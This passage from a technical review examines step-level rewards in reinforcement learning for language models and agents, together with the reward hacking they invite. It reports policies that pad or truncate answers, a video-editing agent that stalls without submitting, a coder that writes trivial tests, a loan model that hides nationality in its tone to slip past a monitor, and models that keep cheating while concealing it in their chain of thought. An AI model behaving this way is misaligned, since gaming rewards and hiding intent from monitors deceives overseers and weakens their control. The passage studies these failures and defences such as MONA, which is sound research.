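Padding works when extra material can raise a score but can't lower it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, faced this problem when they trained a language model to compare two answers, write a critique and name the better answer. They wanted to reward critiques that agreed with human-written ones. One measure of agreement is recall, the share of the person's points that the model's critique covers. If the person made two points, a three-point critique that covers one of them has a recall of 0.5, while a twelve-point critique that covers both has a recall of 1, even though its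 other ten points match nothing.

Wang and colleagues report that recall tends to cause reward hacking. They chose F1 instead, which also depends on how many of the model's own points match and falls from 0.40 to 0.29 in this example. Beforehand, when the strongest model they tried compared all the points in 49 critiques, recall had agreed with human labels on 46 and F1 on 42. A score can therefore be more accurate on existing text and still be worse to train on.

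An agent can also increase its reward by doing too little, because a scorer that checks for mistakes finds fewer in a short answer and none in an empty one.

### Unsupervised process reward models and PURE

Gadetsky and colleagues observed both of these behaviours while testing a process reward model they had trained without human labels or known answers. Their method puts a plus or a minus after each step of a solution and measures the probability a language model assigns to those marks. A higher probability means that the position the marks give for the first mistake is more plausible. The language model processes about 13 solutions in a row, so the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. They then train the process reward model to choose positions that together score well on this measure.

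This training could also be exploited, because the joint score could become very high when every solution in a batch had the same label, such as "no mistakes", whatever the solutions contained. Gadetsky and colleagues added a penalty that applies when more than about three-quarters of the solutions in a batch are labelled as having either a mistake at the first step or no mistake. The trained model was better at finding first mistakes than the same language model was when it scored each solution separately. On ProcessBench, the score rose from 49.8 to 58.3 for school-level problems and from 26.6 to 39.8 for the hardest set.

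They then used the model to reward three policies and compared it with a supervised scorer trained on the same solutions with human labels. They used both scorers with PURE, a training method that another group published in 2025. PURE replaces the sum of the step rewards with approximately their minimum. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, the sum is 2.8 and the minimum is 0.2. Adding a fifth step that scores 0.9 raises the sum to 3.7 but leaves the minimum at 0.2, so a policy can't increase its reward by padding a solution with high-scoring steps.

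The minimum creates the opposite temptation, because every further step is another chance to lower it. If each step has an independent 5% chance of a low score, a ten-step solution has a 40% chance of containing at least one, and a one-step answer has only a 5% chance. PURE's developers themselves say that it delays hacking but doesn't prevent it when the step scores are the only reward. With each scorer as the only reward, over 532 training iterations, this happened:

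| Policy | Supervised scorer | Unsupervised scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapsed within 50 iterations | No sign of hacking |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapsed after several hundred | No sign of hacking |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed around iteration 30 | Collapsed around iteration 100 |

Each combination had three runs with different random seeds. Under the supervised scorer, the policies ended up writing empty or almost empty answers, which received a reward of about 0.65. Under the unsupervised scorer, the one policy that collapsed wrote a single correct step and stopped. For example, when asked for the sum of the values of $n$ for which $|2n-7|=3$, it wrote only that there were two cases, $2n-7=3$ and $2n-7=-3$, and received a reward of 0.99. The scorer rated that step correctly, but the reward was flawed because it didn't require a final answer.

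To find out why the two scorers failed differently, the researchers trained a third with the ordinary supervised method on labels produced by the unsupervised scorer. The policy no longer wrote empty answers, but it learned to put its whole solution into one long step. This suggests that the kind of exploit depended much more on the labels than on how the scorer was trained. A one-step solution also defeats the purpose of step rewards, because one score covers the whole solution.

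PURE's developers recommend adding an outcome reward, given for correct final answers, on a tenth of the problems. This didn't reliably delay hacking in these experiments, and hacking came sooner with the smallest policy and the supervised scorer. A tenth may be too little. Suppose full solutions are right 70% of the time and have a minimum score of 0.6, while a one-step answer scores 0.98. Stopping after one step then gains 0.38 on every problem and loses an average outcome reward of 0.7 on a tenth of them, for a net gain of 0.31 per problem. If every problem carried the outcome reward, stopping early would lose 0.32 on average. Gadetsky and colleagues mention a larger share or different weights as possible improvements but didn't test them.

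When training did not collapse, the unsupervised scorer raised the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's average score on three mathematics benchmarks to 47.3%, compared with 43.2% when the only reward was for correct final answers. For runs that collapsed, the paper reports results from the last checkpoint saved before the collapse, so getting those results in practice depends on someone noticing the collapse and returning to that checkpoint.

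### A video editor that stopped delivering

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* documents an agent that kept working but often didn't submit anything. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on four types of film-trailer editing task: choosing shots, ordering them, trimming them into a rough cut, and adding sound and transitions for a fine cut. The 716 training tasks and 81 test tasks shared no films. A program graded the choice and order of shots, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the fine cuts, and both contributed to the grades for rough cuts.

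A smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged individual turns. It gave +1 for new relevant information, a verified correction or a real advance in the edit, 0 for routine work and −1 for errors, and the system averaged three such votes. Turn $t$ of attempt $i$ then received the advantage

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda\,A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$$

The outcome term $A_i^{\text{out}}$ is the usual GRPO advantage. The process term $A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$ compares the judge's score for the turn with the scores from other attempts at the task at the same turn number, and divides the difference by their standard deviation. One version kept the weight $\lambda$ at 0.5 for all 50 updates, while the other kept it at 0.5 until update 20 and then lowered it to zero by update 30.

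The last column of the table gives the share of attempts that ran out of turns, context or output length:

| Training | Choosing | Ordering | Rough cut | Fine cut | Overall | Ran out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome-only GRPO | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Judge, fixed weight | 0.482 | 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
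| Judge, decaying weight | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |
| Self-distillation, answers | 0.606 | 0.267 | 0.219 | 0.162 | 0.277 | 1.5% |
| Self-distillation, suggestions | 0.129 | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.0% |

(The 0.46 follows from the other scores in its row.)

With a fixed weight, the judge's score kept rising during training, but the outcome reward fell after update 30. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. It averaged 85 turns on the ordering tasks, compared with 32 after outcome-only training. It scored 0.482 for choosing shots, about what an agent would get by selecting every available shot.

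The comparison between attempts may explain this better than the stalling example does, because the formula never adds up the judge's scores over an attempt. Suppose that at turn 30, seven of eight attempts look at a new frame and get +1, while the eighth submits its result and gets 0 because submitting is routine. The process term for submitting is then about −2.5, and half of that, about −1.2, can outweigh the outcome advantage of a good attempt. The judge's rule against repetition applied only when the agent ran exactly the same shell command three turns in a row with the same output, so an agent could avoid it by looking at a slightly different frame each time.

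Lowering the weight to zero prevented most of the damage and kept some of the benefit. The agent still looked at more images per attempt than after outcome-only training (130 versus 84), but it nearly always finished. The gain was largest on fine cuts, which took the untrained agent 87 turns on average. The judge had rated 17% of those turns good and 36% bad, compared with 43% to 55% good and about 10% bad in the other tasks. An outcome reward gives good and bad turns the same credit, so it probably assigns credit least accurately when an attempt contains many of both.

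This is thin evidence for the size of the gain, because each row of the table comes from a single training run. The researchers evaluated every test task four times, which reduces sampling noise but doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. The run with the decaying weight also started from update 20 of the fixed-weight run, and the researchers chose when to lower the weight after seeing that run's curves. In a new run, hacking might begin before update 20.

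Almost 90% of the overall lead over outcome-only training comes from the 26 fine-cut tasks. An AI model from the same family as the turn judge graded these tasks, so shared preferences may account for part of the gain. On the two task types graded entirely by a program, the decaying weight raised one score and lowered the other. The evidence that hacking occurred is stronger, because the rise in unfinished attempts from 0.3% to 44.1% is far too large to be sampling noise, although one run can't show how often hacking would happen.

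Self-distillation failed in a different way. The student hardly changed when the teacher was given the reference answers, but when the teacher was given a suggested next action, the student's reasoning shrank from 644 characters per turn to 59, and in a third of its attempts it never looked at an image. The student may have learned to skip the reasoning because the teacher, with the next action already in its prompt, had little need to reason before acting. Both versions trained on one attempt per task instead of eight and received no outcome reward, so the comparison with GRPO is uneven.

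### Seeing the score and the result diverge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this kind of divergence in 2022 for reward models that score whole answers. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller "proxy" models on its verdicts. They then optimised policies against the proxies while tracking both scores. The proxy's score kept rising, but the stand-in's score rose, peaked and fell. In reinforcement learning, it roughly followed

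$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the true score peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is about 2.7 and is back to zero at about 7.4. Larger proxies and more training data for them gave better results, but the curve still bent.

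A designer can't know the constants in advance, so the practical method is to plot the judge's average score next to a measure of true success on held-out tasks. The problem starts when the judge's score keeps rising but true success begins to fall. Checks with too few attempts can miss this fall. Detecting a drop in success from 40% to 30% at twice the standard error takes about 180 attempts at each check, and detecting a drop from 40% to 36% takes about 1,200.

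Checks also have to be frequent because some runs fail quickly. Gadetsky and colleagues saved their policies every 50 iterations, and one run collapsed before its first save. Other failures are slow. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

Between checks, easier measurements can give a warning. When collapse occurred in the mathematics experiments, the step reward and KL divergence jumped suddenly and answer length dropped sharply. In the video experiment, the numbers of turns and unfinished attempts rose. A designer should therefore look for an abrupt change in length in either direction.

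### Differences and limits

Rewarding the change in a progress estimate instead of its level removes the incentive to stall, because gains and losses cancel, as in potential-based shaping. In Müller and Kudenko's robot tasks, rewarding the change worked more reliably than rewarding the level, which provides some evidence for this.

An agent may find ways to inflate the estimate, for example by claiming to have checked its work, but it can gain no more than the difference between the starting estimate and the maximum. If the estimate drops to zero at the end and only the true result counts, the agent gains nothing by inflating it.

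The protection disappears if the designer removes the negative rewards. Suppose a model makes a mistake that lowers its chance of success by 0.6 and then corrects it. The rewards for the two steps, −0.6 and +0.6, cancel. If the designer clips every negative reward to zero, the same two steps earn 0.6, and the model can increase its total reward by making mistakes and fixing them.

Clipping from above has the opposite effect. In the stalling example, the designer could give a reward of 0 for a plausible step and −0.1 for a bad one. Fifty plausible steps then add nothing, and the agent gains reward only by succeeding. But on a hard task, this can make giving up the best choice. If the agent has a 30% chance of success and expects four of its ten steps to be marked as bad, its expected reward is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 if it tries and 0 if it does nothing.

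Limiting the total step reward per attempt avoids this. If the limit is 0.5, stalling earns 0.5 and the honest attempt earns 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. But the agent reaches the limit after five good steps, so the judge's approval of later steps has no effect. The limit also has to stay well below the reward for success.

### Paying for steps only after success

Another remedy is to withhold the step rewards if the attempt fails. In the stalling example, an agent that never finishes earns nothing, and the honest agent earns 0.9 × (1 + 1) = 1.8. This removes the reward for never submitting, but it doesn't stop padding. An agent that takes 50 plausible steps and then succeeds 90% of the time earns 0.9 × (5 + 1) = 5.4. The designer therefore still needs a limit, an average or a minimum to keep agents from gaining reward by adding steps.

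Wang and colleagues used such a gate when training their model to compare answers. The model received 0 for choosing the worse answer and 1 for choosing the better one, plus a bonus if the critique behind that correct choice was sound. The bonus was needed because a choice between two answers is easy to guess. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in about a quarter of the cases where it chose correctly. When they gave the bonus for wrong choices too, critique quality stopped improving later in training and sometimes declined.

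The gate had only a small effect on accuracy. Across seven benchmarks, the paper reports an average of 0.648 with the gate and 0.628 without it, but the seven scores it lists for the gated model average 0.634. The gain is therefore about 0.6 percentage points, and the model without the gate did better on two of the benchmarks. Removing the critique bonus entirely lowered accuracy by about 1.9 points.

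The gate also suits this task unusually well, because a wrong choice almost always came with a flawed critique. But a coding agent that fails at turn 60 may have done 50 turns of good work, and a gate would give it no credit for them. On tasks where the agent rarely succeeds, step rewards would then be too rare to help it explore.

### Retraining the scorer

A scorer becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the text the scorer learned from. Wang and colleagues had human critiques for only part of their data, so they trained a second network to predict the reward for the rest. This network's accuracy declined during training when they left it fixed, but stayed high when they updated it at every step on the model's latest critiques. The final model was also better with these updates. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the whole method lengthened a training step from 156 to 196 seconds.

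Models trained with the critique bonus on some examples and only the outcome reward on the rest did worse than models trained on the outcome reward alone. The researchers attribute this to conflicting signals. Gadetsky and colleagues also used different rewards for different problems, adding outcome rewards to a tenth of them.

Retraining works only if the new labels are sound. Wang and colleagues could get sound labels easily because a person's critique of two answers stays valid however the model's own critique changes, and another language model could compare the two critiques. There is no such reference for an agent's newest exploit, so the agent's designer has to label fresh turns by hand, run continuations from them, or learn from final results, as PRIME does. Retraining on labels from the judge that the agent has already fooled will only reinforce the error.

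### Whether dense rewards make hacking less likely

Step rewards might also reduce hacking. An agent that otherwise always gets zero will learn the first trick that gets it any reward, but rewarding partial work gives it another way to improve. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tried dense rewards in a coding task where the model could overwrite the tests that graded it, and report that the experiment "did not produce clear results" (*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*).

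We can learn little about credit assignment from that result. The researchers say they changed the distribution of rewards, and they trained with GRPO, so the experiment probably compared ways of scoring whole programs. Partial credit might give 0.6 to a program that passes six tests out of ten. This separates better programs from worse ones, but every token in a program still gets the same advantage.

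In both the mathematics and video experiments, step scores introduced exploits that didn't appear with the outcome reward alone. But an agent can't easily fake a correct final answer or the right order of shots. Neither experiment tested an outcome reward that is easier to exploit, such as one based on tests that a program can overwrite. In that case, a judge that marks down the step where the overwriting happens might prevent the exploit.

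## Limiting the planning horizon for the sake of oversight

An exploit can take two steps, an early one that looks harmless and a later one that collects the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds such plans because credit assignment reinforces early actions for the later rewards they lead to. Some researchers therefore also use step rewards to prevent later outcomes from reinforcing earlier actions.

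### Judging the work instead of the result

The research organisation Ought argued for this in *The spectrum* (2022). Outcome supervision adjusts a system according to how good its results are, while process supervision judges whether each part of the work is sensible. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its plan and parts, even though they had not seen similar telescopes succeed.

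Ought gives two reasons to prefer process supervision. First, the outcomes of some important tasks, such as forecasting a policy's effects over decades, arrive too late to train on. Second, a capable system trained on a measure of success may learn to raise the measure without succeeding at the task, for example by tampering with a sensor. Training a business adviser on a supervisor's judgement instead of on returns teaches it to give advice that looks good in advance rather than in hindsight.

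The approach requires breaking a long task into short ones that people can judge separately. Ought also admits that designers have a strong incentive to train all the parts together on a chosen metric, because doing so can almost always improve that metric. The parts then gradually lose their separate meanings.

Rewarding every step doesn't by itself remove the incentive to plan for later rewards. If the algorithm still adds those rewards to the credit for each step, the agent learns to take steps that look good and also lead to a high final reward, even one it gets by cheating.

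### One step of optimization, with a forecast

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, cut the connection. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In each state, training favours the action with the highest

$$r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. No later reward counts towards the action. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer expects to help.

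Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A grader gives a reward of 0.1 for correct tests, without checking whether they cover the problem. The program's reward is the fraction of the tests it passes. The agent can write either thorough or trivial tests, and at first it writes each kind half of the time. On average, its programs pass 50% of the thorough tests and 95% of the trivial ones.

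| First action | Reward for the tests | Average reward for the program | Credit in ordinary training | Credit in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.1 | 0.50 | −0.225 | 0 |
| Trivial tests | 0.1 | 0.95 | +0.225 | 0 |

Ordinary training teaches the agent to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the agent has no reason to prefer either kind, so it will tend to keep its original habits. If the overseer recognises that thorough tests are more useful and gives them 0.15, the agent starts to favour them under MONA. Ordinary training still favours trivial tests, because they earn a total of 1.05 and thorough ones earn 0.65. A small improvement in the overseer's judgement can therefore correct the agent under MONA, while ordinary training would need a bonus of more than 0.45 to outweigh the later reward.

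Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version with causal influence diagrams, which show what an action can affect and which of those things count towards the agent's objective. A MONA agent has an incentive to influence its immediate reward and the approval, but not later states or rewards, whereas an agent in ordinary training has an incentive to influence all of them.

The theorem covers an agent's incentives but not its actual behaviour. An agent might set up an exploit by accident, because the first step looked good for another reason. A language model may also bring plans or goals from its earlier training, and removing the reward for a plan doesn't guarantee that the model will abandon it.

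### How this differs from shaping

The approval is a kind of shaping reward, as Farquhar and colleagues say. Potential-based shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so writing trivial tests would still earn the most reward. MONA, however, can change which policy is best because it deliberately ignores part of the reward.

MONA's formula is almost the same as the one-step case of Cheng and colleagues' heuristic method. They treat the difference between the guess and the true value as a bias to remove, but in MONA that difference provides the protection. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the true optimal value of the next state, MONA finds the optimal policy under the original reward, which may be an exploit if that reward has a loophole. The overseer's forecast therefore helps only if it leaves out the gains from cheating.

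A related proof shows that if the approval equals the value of continuing with an expert's policy, the resulting agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. MONA can therefore in principle do better than imitation.

### Three tests of MONA

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, each designed to contain a multi-step exploit. In the two that used language models, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards the first step.

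One was a coding task like the example above, in which Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests and then a program. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. With ordinary training, it learned to write simple tests that its programs could pass easily. It earned a higher measured reward than the MONA model but did worse on high-quality tests that it had never seen. The plots cover ten training runs per method.

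In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the text. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. Its score was higher than is possible without information about nationality, and fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without that information, and the same change didn't affect its score.

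The penalty for mentioning nationality didn't cause the hiding. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign and rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary model still hid the information. They suspect that it already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. The reward for correct loan decisions was enough to make the hidden signal useful.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push in both. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so the second box offsets the penalty for 100 extra steps, twice the length of the longest episode. The one-step agent did the intended task, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera.

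The forecasts in that test came from the value function of a policy that already behaved as intended. When the researchers added noise to the forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without the exploit, but a designer who can't detect the exploit would have trouble finding that horizon.

### An overseer learned from data

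Real overseers don't have a correct value function. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced it with two classifiers, one predicting the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of the exploit, and used the difference between the two probabilities as the approval.

| Training | Exploit | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, released data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
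| MONA with exact approval, released data | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm what the original researchers' released data contain, so they don't independently repeat the training. The last row comes from a run of 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that rarely pushes a box into the hole has little chance to cheat, as Heath points out, so this result can't show whether learned approval is safe. Training a classifier to predict the exploit also requires someone to recognise the exploit in the data, and MONA is meant for cases where nobody can.

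### What the agent gives up

An agent trained this way can discover only strategies whose steps the overseer recognises as good. In its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move, known as Move 37, that experts first took for a mistake. An overseer scoring that move in advance would probably have given it a low score. Because Go has an exact measure of winning, training AlphaGo with MONA would have ruled out a brilliant move without preventing any exploit. The case for judging the process is much stronger for a forecast whose result nobody will know for 30 years, because there is no outcome reward to give up.

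Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought monitoring and correcting exploits would usually be enough.

MONA also doesn't prevent exploits within a single step. In the coding task, the model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. An agent can also gain approval by making an action sound more useful than it is, and letting it explain its actions to the overseer may make this easier. The steps therefore have to be small enough for the overseer to judge. Running one command per turn may be small enough, but a turn in which the agent writes and runs a long program may contain a whole plan.

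Shorter steps leave more of the planning to the overseer. A designer can compromise by counting the next few rewards and using the overseer's approval in place of later ones. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon tended to improve performance but also made the exploit more likely.

### When approval depends on results

Running the task onwards from each action to improve the approval can bring the exploit back. In the coding example, a frozen copy of the model would pass 95% of the trivial tests and half of the thorough ones, so approval based on its results would again favour trivial tests.

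Farquhar and colleagues saw this happen in the loan task when they based approval on a frozen model's decisions. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led that model to the answer associated with the applicant's nationality. It didn't need to coordinate with its own later behaviour, because the frozen model responded to the same hints.

In the safest form of approval, the overseer judges whether the action would help if the overseer completed the task. This is restrictive, so the experiments mostly used an overseer's prediction of how useful the action would be if the agent continued. Consulting better forecasters permits more strategies but can lead the overseer to approve an exploit. For instance, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without telling the overseer why.

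This excludes many of the most accurate sources of step rewards. The researchers rule out labels like Math-Shepherd's, and Setlur and colleagues' progress rewards also depend on how continuations turn out. A designer can still use continuations to check an AI judge. But training the judge to match them would build the outcomes into its approval, and using them to choose among many judges would do the same to a lesser degree.

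### Pressure on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought before they act, and overseers read it for signs that a model is planning to cheat. Scoring this text step by step is a form of process supervision, but it rewards the model for writing whatever the scorer likes.

Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average, an exploit earns 1, and a grader subtracts 0.8 whenever the model's reasoning mentions the exploit. Exploiting openly now earns 0.2, less than honest work, but exploiting without mentioning it still earns 1. Training may then lead the model to work honestly, or to use the exploit without mentioning it in its reasoning.

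Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported evidence of this problem in 2025. Penalising reasoning that showed an intention to cheat could improve the model's behaviour when the pressure was limited, but under stronger pressure the model kept cheating while revealing less in its reasoning.

Small amounts of such pressure may do little damage. Automated graders accidentally saw the reasoning of some later OpenAI models during training, but OpenAI found no clear sign that this had made the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research mostly agreed in its external review, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

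Another reassuring result is that models are bad at controlling their reasoning when asked to, for example by avoiding a certain word. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, most of the models tested succeeded less than 10% of the time, and reinforcement learning with checkable answers lowered the rate. But these tests measure whether a model can follow an instruction, and training can change what a model writes without deliberate control by the model. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model's reasoning would stay revealing if graders scored it during training.

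In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines include hiding the step-by-step reasoning from automated graders so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. Graders would still penalise attempts to exploit the training environment.

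OpenAI has since given monitoring a larger role. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company measures during training how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI proposed in December that the first safety threshold shared between companies should focus on this ability, which OpenAI finds harder to maintain as models improve.

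Hiding the reasoning from graders stops their scores from shaping it directly, but later rewards can still shape it. In the loan task, the hidden signal developed because the reward for the decision was also credited to the text written before it. MONA prevented this, but a designer can't easily do the same for a chain of thought. If neither a grader's score nor a later reward is credited to the reasoning, the model gets no training signal for reasoning well. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason from rewards for their final answers.

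Process supervision remains possible without grading private reasoning, because a judge can score the commands an agent runs, the tests it writes or the steps of the solution it presents. OpenAI had earlier suggested that supervising steps might make models both more capable and better aligned, if its results in mathematics carried over to other fields. The labels in that work applied to the written solution, which is also what a user needs to check. However, a judge that sees only an agent's actions may be unable to tell a well-planned search from a lucky one, and it may penalise a sensible command whose purpose the agent explained only in its reasoning.

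## Testing whether step rewards helped

If an agent improves after a designer adds step rewards, the cause may instead be more computation or better settings. To find the cause, the designer has to test the rewards before training, monitor them during training and compare the trained agent with a fair baseline afterwards.

### Before training

The designer first scores the steps of attempts with known outcomes, ideally several attempts per task, then runs the AUC check that flagged the harmful teacher scores in the Salesforce study. A successful attempt should usually have a higher average step score than a failed attempt at the same task. With 100 successful and 100 failed attempts, the AUC of a useless score has a standard error of about 0.04, so a result below 0.58 could easily be due to chance.

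A signal can pass this check without assigning any credit. In the ten-choice task, a score that gives the tenth choice 1 after a success and 0 after a failure has a perfect AUC, but it is the same as the outcome reward.

The designer therefore also has to check a sample of individual step scores. This means fully restoring the state just before and just after each sampled step, running continuations from both points, and comparing the results with the step's score. Checking 200 unrelated steps with 20 continuations from each point takes 8,000 continuations in total. Checking all ten steps in each of 20 attempts also covers 200 steps but takes only 4,000, because the point after one step is also the point before the next. However, these steps are less varied.

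### During training

The designer should plot the step reward and the true outcome separately, because the total reward can rise while the agent gets worse at its task. Suppose an agent earns 0.1 for every plausible step and 1 for success. At first it takes 10 such steps and succeeds 50% of the time, for an average total of 1.5. Later it takes 20 and succeeds 20% of the time, for an average total of 2.2.

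If the scorer also learns during training, the average score it gives can rise even when the agent hasn't changed. Scoring a fixed set of old attempts with each new version of the scorer shows how much of the rise comes from the scorer.

### A fair baseline

The main comparison is with an agent trained on the outcome reward alone, using the same model, data and total computation. The designer scores both agents only by outcome, on held-out tasks. A baseline figure quoted from another paper isn't enough, as the GACA results showed.

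Bahrpeyma recommends giving every method a comparable tuning budget. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings of a new method that are all equally good, and each measurement has a random error of about 2 points. The best of the 20 will look about 3.7 points better than it is, while a baseline run once gets no such advantage. Choosing the settings on separate tasks removes this bias. Equal tuning is still necessary, because a better learning rate can bring a real gain unrelated to credit assignment.

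Training runs also differ by chance. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two methods with three runs each has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the difference must be nearly 5 points to be twice its standard error. With ten runs per method, 2.7 points is enough. Testing a single trained model many times, as in the video-editing experiment, doesn't reduce this variation.

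Bahrpeyma suggests also comparing step rewards that change during training with the best fixed signal and with a frozen version of the same signal. Without these comparisons, researchers can't tell whether a gain comes from the signal's content or from its changes during training. He also distinguishes tasks that naturally have rare rewards from tasks where researchers have removed the usual step rewards, as Ren and colleagues did with their walking robots. Tasks of the second kind may keep a smooth structure that a learned reward can easily recover.

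### Removing the information but keeping the form

Step rewards can change training even when they contain no useful information, for example by changing the size of the updates. Controls that keep the form of the rewards but remove information can separate such effects from the effect of the information itself.

Shuffling the scores among the steps of each attempt keeps the total but discards their original placement. Dividing the total evenly does the same and also removes the variation between steps. If either version works as well as the original, the placement didn't matter. In Chan and colleagues' dialogue experiment, the even split achieved most of the gain. Random rewards with the same average and spread also remove the information about which attempts were good.

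An agent can still learn from a shuffled signal, but more slowly, so the designer should compare learning speeds as well as final results. In the ten-choice task, suppose the third choice scores +0.4 if right and −0.4 if wrong, the other choices score 0, and each score affects only the choice it is assigned to. After shuffling, the third choice receives its own score one time in ten, so its right option averages +0.04 and its wrong option −0.04. The other choices still average zero.

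Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) ran a control of this kind in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*. They rewarded each token according to its probability under a separate language model, the verifier. They trained a small Qwen model separately with each of eight verifiers, one of which had random parameters. AI judges compared each trained model's answers with the untrained model's on 805 prompts. Counting ties as half a win, the model trained with the random verifier had a win rate of 55.8%, and those trained with the real verifiers had win rates of about 59% to 70%.

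A verifier with no knowledge of language therefore beat 50% by more than a quarter of the best verifier's margin. The roughly three-point gap between the random verifier and the weakest real one could be due to chance. Gorbett and Shirazi tested their method on four model families but ran this control on only one model.

### When random rewards work

In 2025, researchers found that random rewards could improve some models greatly. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and five different rewards. The model began at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and gained:

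| Answers that earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half of all answers | 21.4 |
| Answers in the requested format, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. Llama and OLMo models, however, mostly stayed level or got worse with random or incorrect rewards. Correct rewards also had a clear advantage for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data. There, the other rewards changed its accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

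A random reward should push a token's probability up as often as down. Shao and colleagues suggest that GRPO makes these pushes lopsided by limiting each update. Suppose a token's probability can change by at most 20% in either direction. A token at 0.9 can fall to the lower limit of 0.72 but can't reach the upper limit of 1.08, because probabilities can't exceed 1. The limit blocks some decreases and no increases, so random rewards make likely tokens even likelier. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly describes such training as mainly changing how varied the model's output is.

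The model increasingly wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it, and the share with code rose from 65% to over 90%. This increase can't explain the whole gain, because if both accuracies had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have added about 8 points, and using code in every answer would have added less than 12.

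*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes two other explanations. One is that the model had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) investigates how uninformative rewards might bring out memorised answers.

The other explanation is the model's strength, since a more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides some evidence for this, reporting that OLMo-2 checkpoints from the middle of training also reached high accuracy in some runs with random rewards. The studies used different prompts, update limits and models, so the question remains open.

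Whichever explanation is right, a large gain over an untrained Qwen model on an old mathematics benchmark is weak evidence that a step reward works. Comparing the step reward with outcome-only training is better, but a comparison within one model family may still measure which method brings out that family's existing behavior faster. Gadetsky and colleagues, for example, trained only Qwen2.5 policies with their scorers. When Shao and colleagues retested two published methods that use very little supervision, both improved Qwen models but often didn't improve others. A designer should therefore test at least two model families, run the random-reward control on each, and include a benchmark newer than the models.

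### What "sample efficiency" counts

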